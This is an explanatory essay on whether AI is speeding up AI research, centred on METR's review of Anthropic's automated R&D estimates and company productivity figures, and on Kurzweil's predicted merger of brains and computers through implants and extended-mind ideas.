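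In September, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The estimate then rose to 1.7 and, with METR's newer data, to 1.9. METR also disagreed with the August account more directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

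Like METR's staff, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These people expected little acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data, which is some evidence of acceleration, though weaker than the data itself would be.

### The evidence readers can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on it, so METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

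Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is reasonable if the causes are specific techniques. It is less persuasive for broad totals, such as the company's spending on AI agents, which would let outsiders better judge the loop without helping competitors much.

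The commercial incentives are unclear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might welcome a story of rapid progress or worry about how regulators would react to it. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, so the cuts probably didn't change its verdict. But they prevent outsiders from judging the evidence for themselves, and outsiders could well disagree with METR, since it describes much of the missing evidence as open to several plausible interpretations.

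### What the companies count

Before METR's study, the public had to rely mainly on figures that the companies chose and published. Anthropic's figures sound much more dramatic than a doubling.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | over 80% in May 2026 | how much the code matters, and all work other than coding |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the level of earlier years | the quality of the code |
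| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | about 12 times in October 2026 | whether the whole company moves faster |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | how hard the work is and how much it holds up the rest |

"Merged" code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared software. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's coding figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic itself warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity.

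Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Under every model, a researcher's effective output more than doubled. He stresses that others at METR disagree.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. If each 1% increase in useful code raises research output by 0.4%, an eightfold rise in useful code makes a researcher 2.3 times as productive. If half of the new total adds nothing, the researcher is only 1.7 times as productive.

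One objection to Kwa's inference is that research also involves work other than coding. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, and so would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that people are producing a lot of code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing. Some of it may be useful, such as extra tests or better charts, but it probably adds less to research per line than the code they wrote before.

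The staff estimates are weaker still. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticized a staff survey in its May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

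Even a real twelvefold speedup on some tasks could only double the overall pace of AI research. This would happen if those tasks took up about 55% of the time and the rest of the work went no faster.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a fourfold claim from earlier in 2026, proposes a stricter meaning. By this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive only if the company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for employees who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point and would have expected much faster AI progress if it had. An employee who says "four times" or "twelve times" may be thinking only of the tasks that AI helps with most.

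In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece Claude had led. If those models overrate Claude's contribution, the estimates are too high, but that bias would have to have grown between February and August to explain such a steep rise.

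Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The data can't support much precision, because there are only two points, and both a straight line and an S-curve fit them perfectly. If the share keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-curve, as the spread of a technology often does, it reaches more than 90% by the same month.

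The share of research that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. If Claude took over 26% of research and did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The pace depends more on the other 74%, where AI helps people without replacing them. METR also heard in its interviews that most of the speed-up comes from AI that assists researchers, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

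OpenAI's claims also rest on its own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But a September 2026 report by Help Net Security said that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. A success with human help still saves time, but how much depends on how often people have to step in and how long they take to understand what the agent has done. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

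### Research without a clear target

Several tests show AI doing very well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can time each attempt, so the model can try one idea after another and keep what works. Success on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. This suggests that the gains aren't limited to tasks with easily measured results, but these are still coding tasks, and Anthropic scored them itself.

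Choosing a question and judging the answer may be harder for AI than engineering. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which is independent of the large AI companies' own measurements. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

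Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge an agent harshly when it approaches their question differently. The models were also weaker than those Anthropic had by October. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. McCandlish, summarizing METR's conclusions, says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If judgment about what to try remains scarce, faster engineering will speed up research until researchers run out of good ideas to give the AI, and then help much less.

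However, a laboratory may need less judgment if trying ideas becomes very easy. An agent that can build and test a hundred mediocre ideas may find one that a thoughtful researcher would have chosen first. This works only if there are enough chips to run the tests, so the experiments bottleneck still applies.

### Arguments for a slower reading

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that anything like an explosion is visible. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is a good challenge to claims based on coding, because a self-reinforcing loop requires models to get better at research as well as write more code. Naam wrote before METR published anything about Anthropic's internal models, which are newer and, according to METR, the source of much of the recent acceleration. His evidence also comes from only one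 company's tests, and flat scores can mean either that models have stopped improving at research or that the tasks don't capture the improvement.

Claude Mythos Preview made a large jump on Anthropic's index, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic simply trained a larger model with more compute than its trend would predict. If so, the jump might be temporary, since progress would slow again as compute returned to trend. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to Epoch's independent ones, which would inflate its scores.

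METR had the compute figures that the essay's author couldn't find, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That is strong evidence against this explanation for the year as a whole. But the finding only concerns an *increase* in the growth rate of training compute. Training compute was still growing, and Anthropic's progress would surely have been slower without that growth. A company can also speed up its research by spending far more on AI agents, without training any model on more chips.

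The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas say that each unit of AI progress is getting more expensive. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which covers how fast capabilities grow, not what they cost. For example, if a company doubles its pace while tripling its spending, each unit of progress costs 50% more.

Rising costs don't prove that the loop is weak, either. A company in a race may choose to spend heavily for a lead of a few months, even if it could make progress for less. A more useful test would be whether a fixed budget buys more progress now than it did before AI took over more of the work. METR saw Anthropic's spending on AI agents over time, but the public report doesn't include enough information to make that comparison.

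### A single step or a loop that keeps accelerating

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, so it could reflect either a single jump or continuing acceleration. Anthropic might have jumped to 1.9 times its old pace and stayed there, or it might have sped up steadily from 1.3 to 2.5 times the old pace over the year, which gives the same average. If the same pattern continued, Anthropic's pace in the year to October 2027 would average 1.9 times the old pace in the first case and 3.1 times in the second. METR says some growth rates have risen further recently, which favors the second pattern, but the supporting figures aren't public.

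METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even a firm finding of no bottlenecks would show only that acceleration is possible, not that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is strong enough to cause it.

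A faster pace in 2027 wouldn't be enough either, because growing budgets could cause it even if the loop were still below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

A pace that kept rising over several generations of models, while the people, chips and money for research stayed the same, would separate the two. A leading company is unlikely to freeze its budget to find out, but it could run a small test with each new model, giving two similar teams the same chips and research problem and letting one use the new model while the other keeps last year's. The second team's progress would show how quickly the research is getting harder, and the difference between the teams would show how much the new model adds. If the gain from a new model repeatedly exceeded the loss from harder problems, the loop would be accelerating on its own. If the gain were smaller, Anthropic's doubling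 would fade once its budget stopped growing.

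## Joining brains to computers

Kurzweil defines the singularity as the merger of human and machine intelligence, so it cannot happen without connecting brains to computers. AI research could keep accelerating without that connection. The merger depends mostly on neurosurgery, materials science and trials of medical implants, which move much more slowly than AI.

### Kurzweil's mechanism

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil contrasts neurons, which work at several hundred cycles a second, with digital chips, which run at several billion. He expects people to link their neocortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles language, planning and abstract thought) to cloud computers in the 2030s. The computers would act as extra layers of the neocortex. By then, he writes, the artificial part of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.

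The link would consist of nanobots, which he describes as robots the size of molecules. PC Gamer quotes him as saying they will go "noninvasively into our brains through the capillaries", the body's narrowest blood vessels. In an earlier talk, which Miles reports in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*, he suggested making them from DNA strands and expected people to receive emails and photos directly in the brain. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book for The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean points out that nobody has yet invented the method and doubts that billions of robots planting electrodes in the brain would count as noninvasive.

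For this to happen, six things have to work:

- Devices must reach the brain without surgery.
- They must record from and stimulate enough places to capture more than a fragment of its activity.
- Engineers must know how the brain represents thoughts, or be able to learn it well enough to translate.
- Information must flow both ways, quickly enough for the cloud to take part in a thought while the person is having it.
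- The devices must be safe and keep working for many years.
- Regulators must allow healthy people to have them.

### Getting into the brain

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, a paralyzed man, became the first recipient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026) reports that the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, and that a robot inserts them because they are so fine and must avoid blood vessels. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* quotes Musk's promise of an almost entirely automated operation in 2026, with threads that pass through the brain's protective membrane so that surgeons no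 longer have to remove it, though this would still be brain surgery.

Synchron, a competitor, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube with 16 electrodes up through the jugular vein until it rests in a large vein beside the motor cortex. In a US trial, six people lived with the device for a year, and it caused no deaths or lasting disability. This is the closest existing approach to Kurzweil's route through the blood vessels. But veins wide enough for the device lie on the brain's surface, where the electrodes pick up only the blurred activity of very many neurons. Users can select and click, but the signal is much too coarse to show which finger they are trying to move. A device that went deeper would have to enter narrower vessels, where it could block the blood supply and cause a stroke.

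In principle, nanobots would get around this. Most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimeter of a capillary, so robots in every capillary would be near most of them. But a capillary is barely wide enough for a red blood cell. A robot inside it would have to stay in place without blocking the flow, draw power, detect a neuron's signal through the vessel wall and transmit it to a receiver outside the head, while billions of other robots did the same. Nobody has demonstrated a device that does all this, even in an animal.

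The nearest result comes from Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in 2025 attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream and into an inflamed part of the brain, where light from outside the head powered them to stimulate nearby neurons. This is progress toward reaching the brain without surgery. But the devices went where inflammation attracted the cells, and they stimulated neurons without recording from them. Other researchers have built DNA robots that deliver drugs to tumors in mice. These robots are containers that open on contact with a particular molecule, and they cannot send signals to a computer.

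Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is closer to Kurzweil's idea than Neuralink is. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, using ultrasound to carry the signals. Ultrasound can pass through tissue, so the approach might avoid putting hardware into the brain. But the launch announcement described a research program, and a company at that stage is years away from a product.

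### What an implant can read

Neuralink's trial is small and has grown steadily so far. The company had put implants in three people by the end of 2024. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* gives a figure of 12 for September 2025, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, gives 21 by late January 2026. By November 2026 there were more than 30. The company therefore added nine people in about four months, then took around ten months to add a similar number or somewhat more. According to Clubic, Musk had forecast in July 2024 that the total would reach a thousand by 2026.

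The implants do work. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants control a cursor as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, at 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one exceeded 10 within his first week. To get this figure, Neuralink asks people to click on highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has N squares, then

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

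On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for 9.8 bits, so 10 bits a second means about one correct click every second. That lets a paralyzed person use a computer, but it offers an able-bodied person no advantage over a mouse.

Typing with a brain implant is slower. BrainGate, a group of US universities and hospitals that has tested brain implants since 2004, asked two people to try to move their paralyzed fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration. Both people used the system at home. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that the faster of the two had a spinal injury and could still speak.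 The other had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and typed more slowly. The top speed of 110 characters a minute was about a fifth faster than the 90 reached five years earlier, in 2021, by a BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting.

Speech decoding has improved faster. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, and Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78, but each system got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to cut the error rate to 2.5% in a man with ALS, though their system decoded fewer words a minute.

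| System | What the person attempts | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | speech | 62 | 24% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | speech | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | speech | about 32 | 2.5% |
| BrainGate, 2026 | finger typing | up to 22 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | finger typing | up to 40 | not given |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | speech | 140 | not given |

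Part of the accuracy in these results comes from language models. If the electrodes narrow a letter down to three candidates, a model trained on English can usually pick the right one. This is very useful for someone asking for a glass of water, but it helps least with unusual thoughts, and a merged mind would especially need those to be read accurately.

### One electrode for every 15 million neurons

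The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 15.6 million of those neurons. An electrode can pick up several neurons at once, but even if each picked up ten, the implant would sample only about one neuron in 1.6 million.

In proportion, this is like surveying the world's population by questioning about 5,000 people, all from the same town. A sample that small can still show which way someone is trying to move a hand, because neurons in the motor cortex tend to change their activity together during the attempt. But it can't show what each neuron is doing, and electrodes in the motor cortex reveal little about areas involved in memory or planning.

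Going from 1,024 electrodes to one per neuron would take about 24 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate, 24 doublings would take more than 175 years. Reaching one electrode per neuron by the end of 2039 would require a doubling every six and a half months.

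Neuralink's plans are much closer to Kurzweil's timetable. In June 2025 it set a goal of more than 25,000 channels per implant by the end of 2028, which would mean doubling about every nine months. At that pace, it would reach one electrode per neuron around 2043. But the device in the trial it announced in November 2026 still has 1,024 channels, and a company can't easily change its design during a trial meant to support approval. Neuralink also can't simply take a thread that works in one small patch of cortex and multiply it by 16 million, because every thread displaces some tissue and every electrode needs power, which heats the brain. Kurzweil's nanobots are supposed to solve this problem, so progress with threads isn't much evidence that he is right about nanobots.

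He might not need one electrode per neuron. A cochlear implant restores hearing with around twenty electrodes, although the auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibers, because the brain learns to interpret a crude signal. More than a million people have received one. The implant is the best precedent for merger, and it partly answers Kean's worry that brains and AI process information so differently that linking them would produce an incoherent jumble. Two systems don't have to work alike if one can learn the other's signals. But a cochlear implant uses a pathway that already carries sound, and nobody knows of an existing pathway that could take in ideas from a computer.

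### Reading and writing thoughts

All the results in the table come from attempted movements. Speech decoders rely mainly on the brain's instructions to the lips, tongue and jaw. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The researchers had given people the sentences beforehand. When they instead asked open questions and let people think freely, the output was mostly nonsense.

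The practical reason for this is that researchers need to know the right answer to train a decoder. They ask someone to attempt a particular word, then match that word to the brain activity. They can't do that with a half-formed idea, because neither they nor the person can say exactly what it is. More electrodes would help with noise, but researchers still wouldn't have the right answers to train on.

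Writing information into the brain is even harder. Surgeons recently gave a third blind person an implant called the ICVP, which stimulates the visual cortex directly, as Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*. The team compares the result to seeing through the holes of a colander. After almost thirty years of development, the device doesn't let people read or recognize faces, and they still need a cane or guide dog.

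Neuralink's equivalent, Blindsight, turns images from a camera on a pair of glasses into electrical pulses. Musk says the vision it gives would at first be like Atari graphics, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que "pronto" llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). In March 2025 he expected the first human implant by the end of that year. The company had reported none by November 2026, and in December he said the implant would come "soon".

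Infobae also points out that Blindsight only stimulates the brain, whereas the N1 implant in Neuralink's other trials records from it. Kurzweil's link has to do both. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have shown a simple version, in which a paralyzed man moved a robotic arm with one set of electrodes and felt its touch through another. In 2021 they reported that the sense of touch cut his median time on a set of object-handling tasks from about 21 seconds to 10. Two-way transfer can therefore be useful even when it carries only a few sensations.

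Memory implants would be closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. He cites some that can partly replace the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. In a 2018 study, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients while the patients successfully remembered images, then stimulated it with patterns based on those recordings. Recall improved by about a third. The stimulation strengthened the patients' own memories but didn't give them knowledge they had never learned, as downloading a fact from the cloud would.

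### Ten bits a second

Musk hopes that implants will eventually let people send information faster than they can speak or type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think this is unlikely however good the electrodes get. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behavior conveys about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

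According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on the bandwidth of brain-computer interfaces, the estimate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits, and a champion who memorizes one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits a second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of the eye gather roughly a billion bits a second.

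If the limit is real, a healthy person would gain almost nothing from a faster way to output words, because conversation at 140 words a minute already carries roughly 12 bits a second by the same calculation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking conclusion that an implant with a huge number of channels might eventually match a phone call.

Neuralink's results fit this picture. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits a second in July 2024, when many of his threads had slipped out of place and only about 15% of his electrodes were active. Later participants had better signals but only slightly exceeded 10 bits a second. This is weak evidence, since people differ and the software had changed. The task may also limit the speed, because anyone needs a moment to find the next square.

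Paradromics, another implant company, claims a much higher rate in its *Clinical Study*, at more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company got this result by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The experiment shows that an implant can carry far more than 10 bits a second. It doesn't contradict Zheng and Meister's limit, which concerns decisions, because the bits describe sounds the sheep heard.

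Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, disputed the estimate itself in 2025. They argued that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second, because the estimate leaves out the constant unconscious corrections that keep a person upright or steady a hand. The brain does make these corrections, and an implant that captured them could make a robotic arm much more graceful. It wouldn't do much for thinking, though, because the corrections are unconscious.

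A better reply is that 10 bits a second can be enough. At that rate, a one-minute request contains 600 bits, enough to pick out one instruction from an astronomical number. A capable AI could then work on it for a day, so the person could do far more even though the link stayed slow. But the person could make the same request aloud, so this benefit of AI is not a reason to get an implant.

Kurzweil could also say that Zheng and Meister measured the brain as it is now, while he expects the cloud to take part in thinking itself. Parts of the brain exchange information with one another far faster than 10 bits a second. The left and right halves of the cortex, for instance, communicate through about 200 million nerve fibers. If people attached another piece of cortex with a connection that rich, the present limit might no longer apply.

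This is the only version of the claim that the 10-bit estimate doesn't weaken, but it is also the hardest to achieve. A link with 200 million channels would have nearly 200,000 times as many as Neuralink's implant. A narrow link adds little to what a voice or a keyboard can do, and a link wide enough to extend the mind is far beyond present technology. A link of intermediate width may be useful, such as for sending a mental image that is hard to put into words, but no experiment has yet shown a healthy person benefiting from one.

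### What trials allow by 2030

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large, final study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. As Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and the company hasn't said how many people will take part or when it will finish. The trial is for people with ALS. According to Capital's *Cipuri implantate în creier*, it will test whether they can control a computer by thought, and how safe and reliable the implant is.

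AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain-computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary, says that researchers will follow participants for 24 months, which Neuralink's announcement doesn't confirm. If recruitment takes a year, the last participant would finish in late 2029. If the company then needs six months to prepare its application and the FDA takes a year to decide, approval would come in mid-2031. If the FDA accepted 12 months of data, approval could come in 2030.

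The closest precedent is NeuroPace's implant, which detects epileptic seizures and stimulates the brain to stop them. It took about eight years to get from the start of its pivotal trial in late 2005 to FDA approval in November 2013. Neuralink may well be quicker, because it has more money and regulators now have more experience with such implants. A first approval for people with severe paralysis is possible by the end of 2030, though a year or two later seems more likely.

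Implants for healthy people are much further away. Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown the technology is safe, according to Contrary Research. But its speech trial excludes healthy volunteers and follows the implant for up to 48 months, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah. The operation can cause bleeding, infection and seizures. Those risks may be reasonable for someone who can't speak or move, but an implant would offer very little to people who can already use a phone.

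The safety record of brain implants is good for an experimental treatment but not for a consumer product. Neuralink says its device had caused no serious adverse events in its first 21 participants. With so few people, even a device that seriously harmed one recipient in eight would have about a 6% chance of producing that record. BrainGate has longer-term data. In 2023, Daniel Rubin and colleagues reported on 14 people who had lived with its implants for a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years. The devices caused six serious adverse events, none of which led to death or lasting disability. At that rate, a million people with implants would have about 180,000 serious events a year. Those older implants had a plug through the skin, which newer ones avoid, so their rate probably overstates the risk of newer implants. Still, a product for healthy people would need a rate orders of magnitude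 lower.

The link would also have to last. Someone who joined their mind to the cloud at 30 would need it to work for half a century, unless they had repeated operations. Some of Arbaugh's threads came out of his brain within weeks. Neuralink changed its methods afterwards and says that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. A few people in academic trials have kept working electrodes for many years, and Nathan Copeland, the man who felt touch through the robotic arm, passed ten years with his in 2025.

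A few healthy people may get implants before any are approved for them. Once the FDA approves a device for one group, US doctors can legally use it for others, though a surgeon who implanted it in a healthy brain would take a serious legal risk. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of brain implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and because the wound didn't heal properly, surgeons removed most of the hardware within months.

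Kurzweil also predicted in 2024 that during the coming decade simple brain-computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do today. If Neuralink's 30 or so recipients doubled every year, there would be about 500 at the end of 2030 and 16 million in 2045, or about one person in 500 worldwide. If they doubled every six months, there would be nearly 8,000 by the end of 2030. Headsets that record brain waves through the scalp could spread much faster because they need no surgery, but they pick up far less than even Synchron's electrodes.

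Kurzweil's strong merger will therefore not happen by 2030, and he doesn't claim that it will. By then a few hundred or a few thousand paralyzed people may use implants to type, talk and control machines, and some blind people may have crude artificial vision. His timetable requires nanobots to go from early experiments in mice to use in healthy people within the following decade, which looks very unlikely. Better AI could speed up some of this work, since it already improves decoders and may help design new materials. It can't shorten the trials much, because researchers have to follow patients for ten years to learn whether an implant stays safe that long.

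## Working with AI without an implant

The weak form of the merger claim is that people and AI already form one system, without surgery, because people rely on phones, chatbots and software agents throughout the day. On this view, implants would only speed up the connection.

Sam Altman wrote in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post published years before he co-founded Merge Labs, that people and machines had begun to merge a few years earlier. He argued that phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He called this co-evolution, because people improved the algorithms while the algorithms changed people. Later stages might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become close friends with a chatbot. He also suggested that people in Silicon Valley had stopped saying "singularity" because the word implies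 a single moment, whereas he expected a gradual process. Émile Torres reports in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that by 2025 Altman was using both words for gradual change. Altman wrote then that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that the merge happens slowly.

Altman's examples show that software influences people, but not that it merges with them. A newspaper editor also influences readers without sharing a mind with them. Altman said he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do, which sounds more like a struggle with something outside him than a union with it. If the phones of 2017 were enough for a merger, we learn little from the claim about AI in the next few years. Torres points out that one could even call early humans rudimentary cyborgs because they made stone tools. The weak claim needs a test for when a tool becomes part of the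 person who uses it.

### When a tool counts as part of a mind

Philosophers already had such a test. In the 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, David Chalmers, who later rebuilt Good's argument, and Andy Clark proposed that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If an implant turned the shape inside the skull, people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that pressing the button is thinking too, since only the location differs.

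They then extend the argument to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there, while Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the information does the same job for him as Inga's memory does for her. Four features make the case convincing:

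- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary. Speed isn't one of the conditions. They imagine a woman with a slow connection between her memory and the rest of her brain, and say she still has her beliefs if she can easily retrieve them. So the limit of about ten bits a second on human output wouldn't rule out this kind of merger.

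"The Extended Mind" (1998) says the Internet would probably fail its test for counting as part of a person's mind, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Today's AI assistants come closer to passing.

**Constant use.** Torres says ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, but someone who opens it twice a week doesn't depend on it the way Otto depends on his notebook. A programmer who writes all their code with an AI agent does depend on it that way, at least at work. Clark and Chalmers allow for this, since they say one person can serve as part of another's mind in a single area of life, as a trusted accountant might.

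An assistant on a phone usually passes the test of **easy access**. Occasional network failures don't matter, because people also lose access to their memories when they sleep. A harder problem is that rewording a question can change the answer. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say that someone holds a belief if that person had to struggle to retrieve it and got mixed results.

**Automatic acceptance.** Otto doesn't check his notebook against other sources. Someone who checks an assistant's answers is treating it as an adviser. By this condition, the people who have merged most fully with AI are those who check its answers least and so adopt its mistakes as their own beliefs.

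**Past acceptance.** An assistant mostly fails this criterion because it composes a new answer each time, though notes and instructions the user has saved would pass. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for thinking that falls between creation a person directs from within and extension by outside processes. Accepting a suggested sentence might be an example, since the writer didn't plan the sentence but did choose to keep it.

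An assistant is therefore a poor store of beliefs for most people. It does better on the looser Tetris test. Someone who works out an argument by drafting, reading the assistant's reply and redrafting is using the assistant much as the Tetris player uses the button.

Clark's 2025 essay *Extending Minds with Generative AI* argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that include resources outside the body. But he doesn't count every useful connection as an extended mind. For *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions using 58 of Clark's publications. Software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's instructions. They concluded that the model and its library didn't make up an extended system, even though the answers depended on the library. The paper is about extending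 an AI rather than a person, but it suggests that someone doesn't merge with ChatGPT just by depending on it.

### Merger as a goal

Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He expected people and superhuman AI to clash if they remained two species that both wanted to be dominant, so he preferred that they form a single team. Hyperdimensional's more recent essay *Humanity's Next Leap* also expresses hope for a faster fusion of people and machines, as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their grasp on the world.

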